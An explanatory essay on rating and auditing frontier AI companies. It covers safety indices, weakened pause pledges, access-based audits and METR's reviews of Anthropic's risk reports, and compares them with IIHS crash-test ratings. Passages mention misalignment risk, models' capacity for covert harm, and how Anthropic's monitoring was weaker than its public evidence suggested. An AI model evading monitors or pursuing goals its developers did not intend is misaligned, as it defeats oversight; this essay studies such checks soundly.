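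The index grades benchmark results as well as disclosures. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmarks, including HELM Safety. But the current harms domain counts for only a sixth of the overall score, so a company whose models do well on benchmarks can still fail.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The index's most important finding this year is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached specified danger levels. Such pledges had been common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies from before Anthropic's change. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

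Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would only consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own.

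No product test could have detected this, because Claude would have given a tester the same answers the day before Anthropic published its new policy as the day after.

It is harder to tell whether the change makes anyone less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic thinks that if it paused alone, it might fall behind less careful rivals, which would be bad for safety. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

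The reviewers respond that conditional promises encourage a collective race to the bottom, since each company can cite the others as its reason for continuing. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but neither promised to stop first. Both would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

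The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if one leading company paused. If its rivals would carry on, Anthropic's argument is strong. If a pause would put pressure on them or prompt governments to act, the old pledge was worth more than Anthropic now acknowledges. Even without resolving this, raters can usefully record that a promise has changed, so that people who relied on the old one find out.

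However, the scores barely reflect the retreat, so someone who looked only at the grades would have missed it. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 from the previous edition and Google DeepMind's by 0.07.

### Ratings with fixed criteria

Two other disclosure-based ratings leave less to each reviewer's discretion. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Their average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

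Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The researchers changed the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that they made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

This index measures openness rather than safety. Many of its indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the model, and a company can earn points by disclosing practices that a safety expert would dislike. DeepSeek finished in the middle group for transparency but got an F in the AI Safety Index. Yes-or-no indicators let a company see exactly which disclosures it lacks, but they can't easily measure how good a practice is.

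SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, grades the safety frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scores 0% on that criterion if it never mentions the matter and 25% if it covers it partially. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

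Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped it write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI later updated its online ratings, in July.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. The case is weaker here than it was for cars, though, because even this combined framework would miss about half the marks. It would score only 28% on analyzing and evaluating risk, where the industry has no good example to copy.

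### How much depends on the reviewers

Critics can object that disclosure-based grades depend on who awards them. In the AI Safety Index, the choice of weights alone can change a grade substantially. Suppose a company deserves a B (3.0) for its benchmark results and an F (0) for its record of real incidents. A reviewer who gives three-quarters of the weight to benchmarks would give it 2.25, a C, while one who gives three-quarters to incidents would give it 0.75, a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed or one harsh grader pulled the average down.

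The institute is also an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that opposes the prohibition loses credit for its opinion, regardless of its safeguards.

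One reply is that judgment is unavoidable. IIHS also had to decide that a poor grade for safety features should add 50 demerits, and Stelling and colleagues had to decide how much each of their criteria should count. But both published their weights. SaferAI's researchers also gave a reason and supporting quotations for each of their 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the sentence it thinks they misread. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, which are useful, but readers can't reconstruct a grade from them.

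A better reply is that the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's paper mostly agree. Five companies appear in both, which makes ten pairs, and the two ratings put nine of those pairs in the same order. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by a single percentage point. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain. But that is only one of six domains, and different people did the grading.

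The ratings agree much less about how good the companies are. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave the earlier version 34%. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries that have managed danger for decades, so it was likely to give low marks. The order of the companies seems fairly trustworthy, but a single grade such as a C+ means little unless readers know what the rater expected.

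### What silence means

A company can have good safeguards and say little about them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested the others privately. A rater who relies on publications would have to treat a developer that tested carefully but published nothing the same as one that didn't test at all.

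The AI Safety Index shows a similar pattern. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but with equal weights it could add at most about 0.07 to an overall score. That is enough to put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but not to explain why Meta scored twice as high as xAI. The content of the answers may matter more, since it gives reviewers something to credit. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them.

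Disclosing little can lower a company's grade. Alibaba Cloud failed risk assessment, where reviewers had almost nothing to assess, but got a C- for current harms, where its benchmark results were better than reviewers expected. Chinese rules also require some companies to file safety assessments with the government, and Chinese companies make fewer voluntary public commitments than American companies do. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer.

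The French company Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is fair for at least one indicator, on whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, because a developer that releases its model's weights can hardly do that. But Mistral also has no published safety framework or whistleblower policy, and releasing open weights doesn't prevent it from writing them. Meta, which has also released open-weight models, came fourth.

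Stelling and colleagues defend penalizing companies for silence by arguing that their criteria cover things companies should make public. Customers and the public can't rely on a precaution they have never heard of, or notice if the company abandons it. Disclosing more is also usually easy. When the Transparency Index began asking companies for their own reports in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Few companies need to hide who can stop a launch, though some details should stay secret, such as those that would help an attacker get past a filter.

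### Paper and practice

The most serious objection is that these ratings reward companies for paperwork. Stelling and colleagues concede that they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether it is any good. A company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold while setting it so high that no model would reach it in time. It could also promise an outside audit and hire a weak auditor, or write the whole policy mainly to satisfy the criteria.

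Companies also break promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

The AI Safety Index partly addresses this problem by considering conduct as well as policy. Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also considered lawsuits and investigative journalism. This works only when the conduct has already become public. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies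 protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it.

Even so, a written promise can help hold a company to account in ways that an unwritten practice can't. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what would count as a violation is still unclear. Employees and journalists can also quote a promise back to the company that made it. The retreat from the pause pledges suggests that companies take written promises seriously, since four companies would have had little reason to rewrite their pledges if leaving them in place had carried no risk.

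A specific promise therefore deserves some credit, but less than proof that the company keeps it. A careful company with thin documents can look worse to outsiders than a careless one with thorough documents. Stelling and colleagues conclude that only independent auditing could tell them apart.

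## The case for auditors inside the company, and who should pay them

To find out whether an AI company keeps its promises, a rater eventually has to look inside the company. Tests show only how a released product behaves, and disclosures show only what the company has chosen to publish. An audit with access lets outside assessors see internal systems or records, or talk to staff. They could check whether staff follow the written safety policy and whether the monitoring it describes catches anything.

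Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers the company's own risks from February to July 2026 and shows how a flaw in a safeguard can stay hidden. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for security, highlights its disclosure that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those eleven months, a rater relying on disclosures would have given Anthropic credit for a flawed safeguard. An auditor with access to the filter's records would have had a reasonable chance of finding the gap, although Anthropic's own staff had the same access and missed it.

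A true statement can also mislead. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR's evaluators, who read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a correction nobody could have made from the public version.

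### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for such audits. It argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that publishing more can't fix this. Many important details are legitimately secret, and others mean little to non-experts. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

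An AI auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because one part can be safe while the company as a whole is not. If a model refuses every dangerous request in a test but the company protects its servers badly, a thief could copy the model and run it without any filters. Auditors would therefore learn little about the danger from the test result. The same reasoning applies to a model that the company uses only internally.

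Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
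- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

The levels describe how far to trust an audit, not how safe the company is. Bad findings about one company at AAL-2 would be more reliable than good findings about a rival at AAL-1. Even in the best audit possible today, auditors have to take some of what the company says on trust, so access won't settle every question.

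Companies have reason to worry about letting outsiders in, because a leaked training method could be very valuable to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

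Several of the nearly 50 authors work for organizations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. These organizations could gain work and influence if audits became standard. That is a good reason for auditors to face some scrutiny themselves, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal calls for accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

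### A grade for being kept out

A company can cooperate with an audit and still withhold the records that matter most. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a four-grade scale whose lowest grade means that the assessors had inadequate access. Financial auditors can similarly decline to give an opinion when they couldn't get enough evidence.

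Putting this grade at the bottom of the scale gives companies a reason to open their records. If "not enough access" were treated as a missing score instead, a company with poor safeguards would prefer it to a bad grade and would have a reason to keep its records closed. The grade is also more informative than an F from a disclosure-based rating, which can reflect either bad practice or a failure to disclose.

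Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they want assessors to help improve a system while the company builds it, as well as judge the result. They first set out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. Assessors then interview those people, and may also speak to users and to communities the system affects. They compare what they learn, along with data, models and experimental results, against a list of best practices, then write a report recommending improvements.

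The evidence that this works is still limited. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, but nobody has shown that the method would work at a company training the most capable models, where the records are far more sensitive. They also assume, without trying to prove it, that a better process leads to a better system.

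Their definition of a third party is also fairly loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department. That much separation may be enough to catch mistakes, but whoever issues a public grade needs more distance from the company.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

METR's reviews of the August risk report show what access adds in practice. One section of the report covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Its eight-step argument includes the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior, and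 that its monitoring and other defenses would probably stop several kinds of catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

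A grade of "low" would have hidden this disagreement, which matters a great deal for the next model. A car with a weak engine may be safe with poor brakes, but that doesn't mean the same brakes would be good enough for a faster car. If METR is right, the main reason to think Anthropic's models are safe gets weaker each time the company makes them more capable.

The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rating based on public disclosures would therefore have scored the monitoring too generously. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security, because showing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public can't examine them and has to take METR's word for how bad they are.

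Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, which again requires readers to trust the arrangement. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to minor changes and did not affect their conclusions. That reflects well on both sides in this case. However, a veto makes published reviews a biased sample, since outsiders would not normally hear about a review that a company had blocked.

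The terms were better the next time. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | AI that speeds up AI research |
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
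| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In November, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Such a statement can't replace the missing evidence, but readers can see from it where they are relying on the auditor. Companies can reasonably keep secrets under this rule, and other audits should probably have the same one.

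METR's work on Anthropic's previous risk report suggests that audits can improve a company's reasoning as well as grade it. METR (2026) found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research in the February report. It then prepared a second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR published both reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed after the first review.

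None of these reviews lets a customer compare Anthropic with its competitors. For that, auditors would need similar access to several companies at about the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies during a single month. METR also stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

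The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning against judging an audit by how much access the auditor had. An auditor can spend months inside a company and learn little, either because nobody knows how to measure the risk or because the company controls which questions come up. In the October review, by contrast, METR had only one confidential document and a few skeptical readers, but still found an important weakness in the argument.

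### Auditors need an invitation

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, so a manufacturer can't stop the test or send in a specially prepared car. AI auditors lack this freedom. A manufacturer that asks for a test outside the regular schedule reimburses the institute for the vehicle.

Even so, IIHS accepts some test results from manufacturers, or from laboratories working for them, because it lacks the time and money to test every model every year. The manufacturer has to follow IIHS's procedure. For a crash test, it sends video, measurements of how far the structure intruded into the cabin, and injury readings from the dummies. IIHS engineers then analyze the data and assign the grade. IIHS doesn't accept outside data for headlights or for the updated moderate overlap crash test, in which part of the car's front end hits a barrier.

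This works because IIHS occasionally retests a vehicle in its own laboratory to make sure the results don't differ much from the manufacturer's. A company that faked its data could be caught if IIHS bought that model. AI raters could accept company data on similar terms for anything they can test from outside, such as how often a released model refuses dangerous requests. But they can't buy a copy of a company's internal monitoring system, so they need the company's consent to test it.

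Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outsiders access like an employee's. So far, Anthropic has gone further. On October 15, it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team, and it gave them company computers and desks. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

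OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations in November. Their assessors can use some internal models and see parts of the training process, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes much tighter limits than the promise implied. Apollo Research, one of the four, may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

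These limits matter because an auditor doesn't always know what to ask for. Employees can point out problems that appear in no document, but they are less likely to do so if the company has to hear about it first. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fairly credits OpenAI with voluntarily admitting credible outsiders for valuable work, while noting that it has not kept its chief executive's promise.

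Access can also make auditors less independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and argues that METR is also too small and too close to the company. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside.

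Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. The argument about closeness is weaker, at least as a claim that METR can't criticize Anthropic, because METR's October review criticized Anthropic while the company still had a veto. Social ties could have subtler effects, such as making evaluators slower to suspect bad faith, and one critical review can't rule those out. In a small field, the people who understand the systems best have often worked with those who build them. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period for anyone moving from a company to its auditor or back. That would help, but it would also make experts harder to find.

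People care about evaluators' independence from movements as well as from companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

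### Who should pay

Insurers pay for IIHS, and they are unusually well suited to do so. They lose money when people crash, so they benefit from accurate ratings that lead to safer cars, and they have little reason to favor any one manufacturer. AI has no equivalent on that scale yet. Insurers that cover harm caused by AI would have a similar reason to fund good tests, but insurers that exclude it would not. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions insurers may use.

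Donors can pay for work that no customer would buy, and they can start at once. Their money keeps a rater independent of the companies, but donors may have their own opinions about AI, and a rater that depends on a few foundations can lose its income when their priorities change. Governments can provide steadier funding and, unlike donors, can pass laws that give auditors access. But governments may also want to protect a national champion or punish a company that has fallen out of favor. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence.

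The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that young people use, gets its funding from several sources and started with an annual budget of $20 million. Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* lists its backers as the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation, the banker Gene Sykes and other philanthropists. Common Sense Media, its parent organization, says that funders have no say in the institute's operation or research.

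That rule prevents the crudest interference, but people at the institute would still know that a harsh rating might lose them a donor. The larger the share of the budget each company provides, the more this matters. An institute would be easier to trust if it published those shares and had funding commitments for several years that no backer could withdraw after a bad grade.

The riskiest arrangement is for a company to choose and pay its own rater. Firms that issue securities, for example, generally pay the credit-rating agencies that grade those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, along with flawed models and weak oversight.

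AI auditors could face even more pressure, because so few companies train the most capable models. An auditor paid equally by four companies, the number in METR's pilot, would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one of them and was dropped. A large accounting firm can afford to lose a client much more easily.

Companies could still pay for audits if someone else chose the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the old system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported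 more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered, but an AI audit system could adopt all of them.

Brundage and colleagues also call for new ways of paying auditors. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardize contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. In the long term, a common fund seems the best way to pay for audits that involve inside access. The largest developers can easily afford it, and if contributions were compulsory, no single company could punish an auditor by withholding its share.

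### Testing without permission

Outsiders can already test released AI products without joining a company's program, but their position is less secure than that of IIHS, which can wreck a car once it has bought it. An AI tester only rents access to a model that runs on the company's servers, and the terms of use may forbid the behavior that a safeguard test requires. Someone who asks a chatbot 500 times for help with a nerve agent looks like an attacker, and a company with good safeguards should suspend the account.

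Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, or legal protections for good-faith research and auditing. Researchers would qualify only if they followed established good practice, and the protection would have to leave victims of any harm with someone to hold responsible. Computer security has a partial precedent in a 2022 US Department of Justice policy, which directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked AI developers to promise protection from both.

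If researchers register in advance to protect their accounts from suspension, the company knows which accounts belong to testers and could treat them differently. A car dealer, by contrast, needn't know that a customer works for IIHS. An AI company could instead agree to restore a suspended account after the researcher proves who they are. The tester would then see the same safeguards as everyone else, including the suspension.

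A safe harbor would protect people who test a product from outside, but it wouldn't give them access inside the company. Auditors need either the company's consent or a law that requires access. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A mandate would answer much of Gyges' objection, since a company could no longer throw out an auditor who displeased it. But if lawmakers let each company choose and pay its own auditor, AI auditors would have the same incentives that credit-rating agencies had before 2008.

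## Whether better grades have meant fewer deaths, and whether AI ratings could show the same

Honest auditors and well-funded testers are worth having only if better grades go with less harm. IIHS has decades of data on this for its crash tests. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that car improvements made in response to five of those tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024.

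The estimate concerns crashworthiness, or how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. It doesn't cover the newer grades for driver-assistance safeguards, for which there is much less evidence.

### How IIHS counts lives saved

Schumacher and colleagues compared death rates in cars rated good with death rates in cars rated acceptable, marginal or poor. They then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had stayed where it was at the start. For each year and each test, the formula is:

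lives saved = F × E × (G now − G at start) / (1 − E × G now)

F is the number of people who died that year in the kind of crash the test represents. E is how much lower the death rate per registered vehicle is for good-rated cars. G is the share of rated cars on the road that are rated good.

Suppose that 1,000 people die in a year, that good cars halve the death rate (E is 0.5), and that the share of good cars has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6, or 500 lives saved. We divide because the 1,000 deaths already reflect the better cars. If no cars had been good, about 1,667 people would have died. If the share had stayed at 0.2, 1,500 would have died, 500 more than actually did.

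People in worse-rated cars wore seat belts less often, so a simple comparison would attribute to the car's design some of the protection that belts gave. Schumacher and colleagues therefore calculated results separately for belted and unbelted occupants and added them. This lowered the total from 52,937 to 48,352, although part of the drop came from leaving out people whose belt use was unknown.

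The table sets their results beside earlier studies that adjusted for such things as the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's weight.

| Test | Lower death rate in good cars, belted | Lower death rate in good cars, unbelted | Lives saved | Earlier adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 47% | 58% | 18,224 | 70%, good compared with poor |
| Moderate overlap front | 19% | 44% | 24,920 | 34% in all crashes and 74% in head-on crashes, good compared with poor |
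| Driver-side small overlap front | 20% | 25% | 3,592 | 12%, good compared with poor |
| Passenger-side small overlap front | 3% | 16% | 185 | None |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% | 1,432 | 22% for cars and 34% for midsize SUVs, for each one-unit rise in roof strength |

The moderate overlap test represents two similar cars colliding head-on with 40% of their widths overlapping, and the small overlap tests use a 25% overlap. IIHS added the passenger-side small overlap test in 2017 so that carmakers would protect both sides of the car.

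The side test has the best support. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of cars rated marginal had a 49% lower risk of dying in a side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 64% lower for cars rated acceptable and 70% lower for cars rated good. Each better grade went with a lower risk, so a buyer could reasonably rely on the whole scale, not just the difference between good and poor.

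Schumacher and colleagues' result for the driver-side small overlap test looks too high. They compared good cars with all others, including acceptable ones, so their newer estimate should be smaller than Teoh and Monfort's from 2023, which compared good cars only with poor ones. Instead, it is 20% for belted occupants, against 12%. Other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explain some of the gap. This makes little difference to the total, because the test accounts for only 7% of the lives saved.

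The moderate overlap test matters more, since it accounts for just over half of the estimated lives saved. Farmer found in 2005 that drivers of cars rated good had 74% lower odds of dying in head-on crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. His estimate for all crashes, which Schumacher and colleagues consider more comparable with theirs, was 34%, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero. Also, about 17,000 of the 24,920 people this test is credited with saving were not wearing seat belts. The test probably saved many lives, but the estimate is less certain than the one for side crashes.

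### How much credit the tests deserve

IIHS (2026) crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer into a 2026 model. The impact crushed the old car's cabin and left the new one's intact. The crash leaves little doubt that cars have improved, but it can't show how much of the improvement was due to IIHS.

The lives-saved formula assumes that without IIHS's tests, the share of good cars would have stayed at its starting level. This probably overstates the tests' effect, because federal rules and the government's own crash tests changed over the same years. If the share in the invented example would have reached 0.5 without IIHS's tests, only the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would be due to them, and the estimate of lives saved would fall from 500 to 250.

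Schumacher and colleagues answer this partly by looking at the timing. The government introduced a side crash test for 1997 models, and IIHS introduced its own in 2003. By the time the government added a side test with a pole for 2012 models, about 90% of the vehicles IIHS had rated already had good ratings. The researchers also tried several ways of limiting the comparison to cars with airbags and electronic stability control, so that they wouldn't credit the tests with the effects of those features. Before they separated people by belt use, the totals ranged from 50,349 to 55,149.

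The timing makes IIHS's influence plausible, but we can't tell from it what carmakers would have done without the tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, was more cautious in its count of lives saved by vehicle technology. It mostly gave no separate credit to testing programs, including its own, because it had already counted improvements that happened at the same time.

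The new estimate also doesn't control for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight. IIHS reported in July that more than half of the recent vehicles with the highest driver death rates were small cars, sports cars or muscle cars. A small car fares worse in a collision with a heavier one, and people may drive muscle cars more dangerously. If poor-rated cars tended to be lighter or to attract riskier drivers, the formula would wrongly attribute some of the resulting deaths to their grades.

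IIHS is evaluating its own program, and its researchers also wrote the earlier studies. Outsiders could check much of the work because the data on deaths come from a federal census of fatal crashes, but the data on each car's features come from an internal database. Some choices made the program look less effective, since the estimate doesn't credit it for encouraging carmakers to fit side airbags, which the tests probably did, or for any improvements to vehicles that IIHS never rated. The figure of 48,352 is an estimate, but it is a reasonable guide to the scale of the benefit.

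### Whether driver-assistance safeguards prevent crashes

A test of driver monitoring is further removed from the harm than a crash test, which recreates the physical event that kills people. After the car sounds a chime, the driver still has to look up, notice the danger and react in time. If drivers often failed at one of these steps, a car could do well in the test but prevent few crashes.

Nobody appears to have shown that cars with better driver-assistance safeguards crash less. The first IIHS safeguard grades would hardly allow the comparison, since most systems were graded poor. Crash data often don't show whether the automation was on. IIHS found in August that police also usually fail to note in crash reports that a driver was using a phone, so the reports would leave out many of the lapses that driver monitoring is supposed to catch.

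Research on partial automation shows how easily a comparison of crash rates can mislead. HLDI, an IIHS affiliate that studies insurance claims, once took early data as evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist system was preventing crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked more closely at the Nissan Rogue. According to IIHS, Rogues with the system rear-ended other vehicles 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centering.

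Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT Assist. The apparent benefit remained, so something other than the automation probably caused at least part of it. Better headlights may explain some of it, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found no significant benefit for BMW's system and concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

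The largest recent study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, found that automatic emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%. Lane departure warning and lane keeping together led to 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, compared with 4.4% fewer in cars that also had lane centering. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centering and 10.6% with it. These differences are too small to show that lane centering adds anything, and the data show which features a car had but not whether they were on.

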